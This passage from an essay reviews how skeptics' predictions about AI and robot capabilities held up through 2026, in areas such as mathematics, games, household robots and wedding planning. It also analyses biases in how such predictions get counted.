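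Marcus's prediction that domestic humanoid robots would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026 looks right so far. Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by November, and it charged little because it wanted the recordings to train its software. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) answered "Not quite" and cited experts who thought wide adoption would take years. If the 2017 panellist had made a nine-year version of their prediction, specifying a 1% error rate and an unfamiliar kitchen, it would probably have been right too.

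### Where the skeptics did best

Across these lists, skeptics have done worst on mathematics. The researchers in 2016, the superforecasters in 2022 and Cotra in 2026 all underestimated progress there, even though Cotra expects fast progress in general. Mathematical answers are easy to check, which helps developers train AI on them. In July 2026 a commenter on *Current Limitations of LLMs* gave being unable to prove the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an absurd complaint about LLMs, but within four months the complaint was no longer absurd.

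Predictions about short text tasks have mostly been wrong as well, but people learned the least from them, because reversing a sentence, saying the date or counting a word depends on how developers feed text to the model and what else they include in its input. Skeptics have done better with predictions about long text. Cotra, who was impressed by AI's mathematics, still called its writing poor in August.

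Predictions about games have had mixed results. Cotra thought AI was a bit ahead of her expectations. In July, *Current Limitations of LLMs* called ARC-AGI-3 one of the biggest gaps between LLMs and people, and two months later GPT-6 Astra got a nearly perfect score on it. But agents still lost at well-designed commercial games like *Slay the Spire* on the lower difficulty levels.

For logistics, the obstacle seems to be reliability over many steps. Suppose that planning a wedding takes 100 decisions, each of which could spoil the day. An AI that gets each one right 99% of the time would get them all right only 37% of the time. A human planner also makes mistakes but usually notices them, which is a large part of what the couple is paying for. If the AI caught nine out of ten of its mistakes, it would get through all 100 decisions about 90% of the time. AI could therefore go from being unable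 to plan weddings to planning them routinely without any dramatic new ability. Cotra's 20% seems a reasonable probability for that.

Skeptics' predictions have held up best for physical work. One reason, according to MarketWatch, is that LLMs could learn from the text on the internet, while nobody had comparable data on how hard to press a mop or how to grip a cup. Companies like Tau are now collecting that data. If missing data was the main obstacle, the past nine years are a poor guide to the next nine, and skeptics' next prediction about a household task may not hold up as long as their last one.

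### How the count goes wrong

Digital Trends' *A.I. can do almost anything now* (2018) opened by saying that skeptics who name a task machines will never do have nearly always been proved wrong. This common belief comes from looking back over tasks that machines have done, which leaves out predictions that held, such as the one about the dishwasher, because they produce no news.

The article then listed six things machines still couldn't do. Two were quite specific. A robot would have to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, a test the article credits to Steve Wozniak of Apple, and a team of robots would have to beat a human football team. A third, performing a three-minute comedy routine that makes half the audience laugh, could have been specific too. The others were writing good novels, devising creative strategies like those of great lawyers and chief executives, and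 "being human". Nobody can score those three without first deciding what they mean, and a reader in 2026 could give the list anywhere from about one to five out of six, depending on the meanings they chose.

Leaving out the unclear entries biases the count toward tasks that are easier for AI. Cotra notes that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. The Olympiad has a score and a date, but whether a wedding is good depends partly on whether the family is happy. A count of only the clear-cut predictions will include too many about mathematics and too few about weddings, so it will make AI look more capable than it is and skeptics' predictions look less accurate than they are.

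Self-scoring adds another bias, though it is hard to say in which direction. Marcus found no failures in his own article. But the LessWrong users who had predicted trouble with dates and reversed text conceded promptly, and so did Taylor, on evidence he could have disputed. Forecasters who publish their scores are probably more honest than average, and those who did badly and kept quiet aren't counted.

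Counting only settled predictions before the deadline can also make skeptics look less accurate than they are. A prediction that AI won't do a task by the end of 2027 can fail at any time before then, but it can't come true until the deadline. Suppose a skeptic makes ten four-year predictions, each with an 80% chance of holding, and that failures are equally likely at any time. About two will fail, one of them in the first two years. Counting only the settled predictions after two years would show one failure and no successes, even though the skeptic is on course to get eight out of ten right. The same effect can make optimists look more accurate than they are, because their predictions can come true early but can fail only at the deadline.
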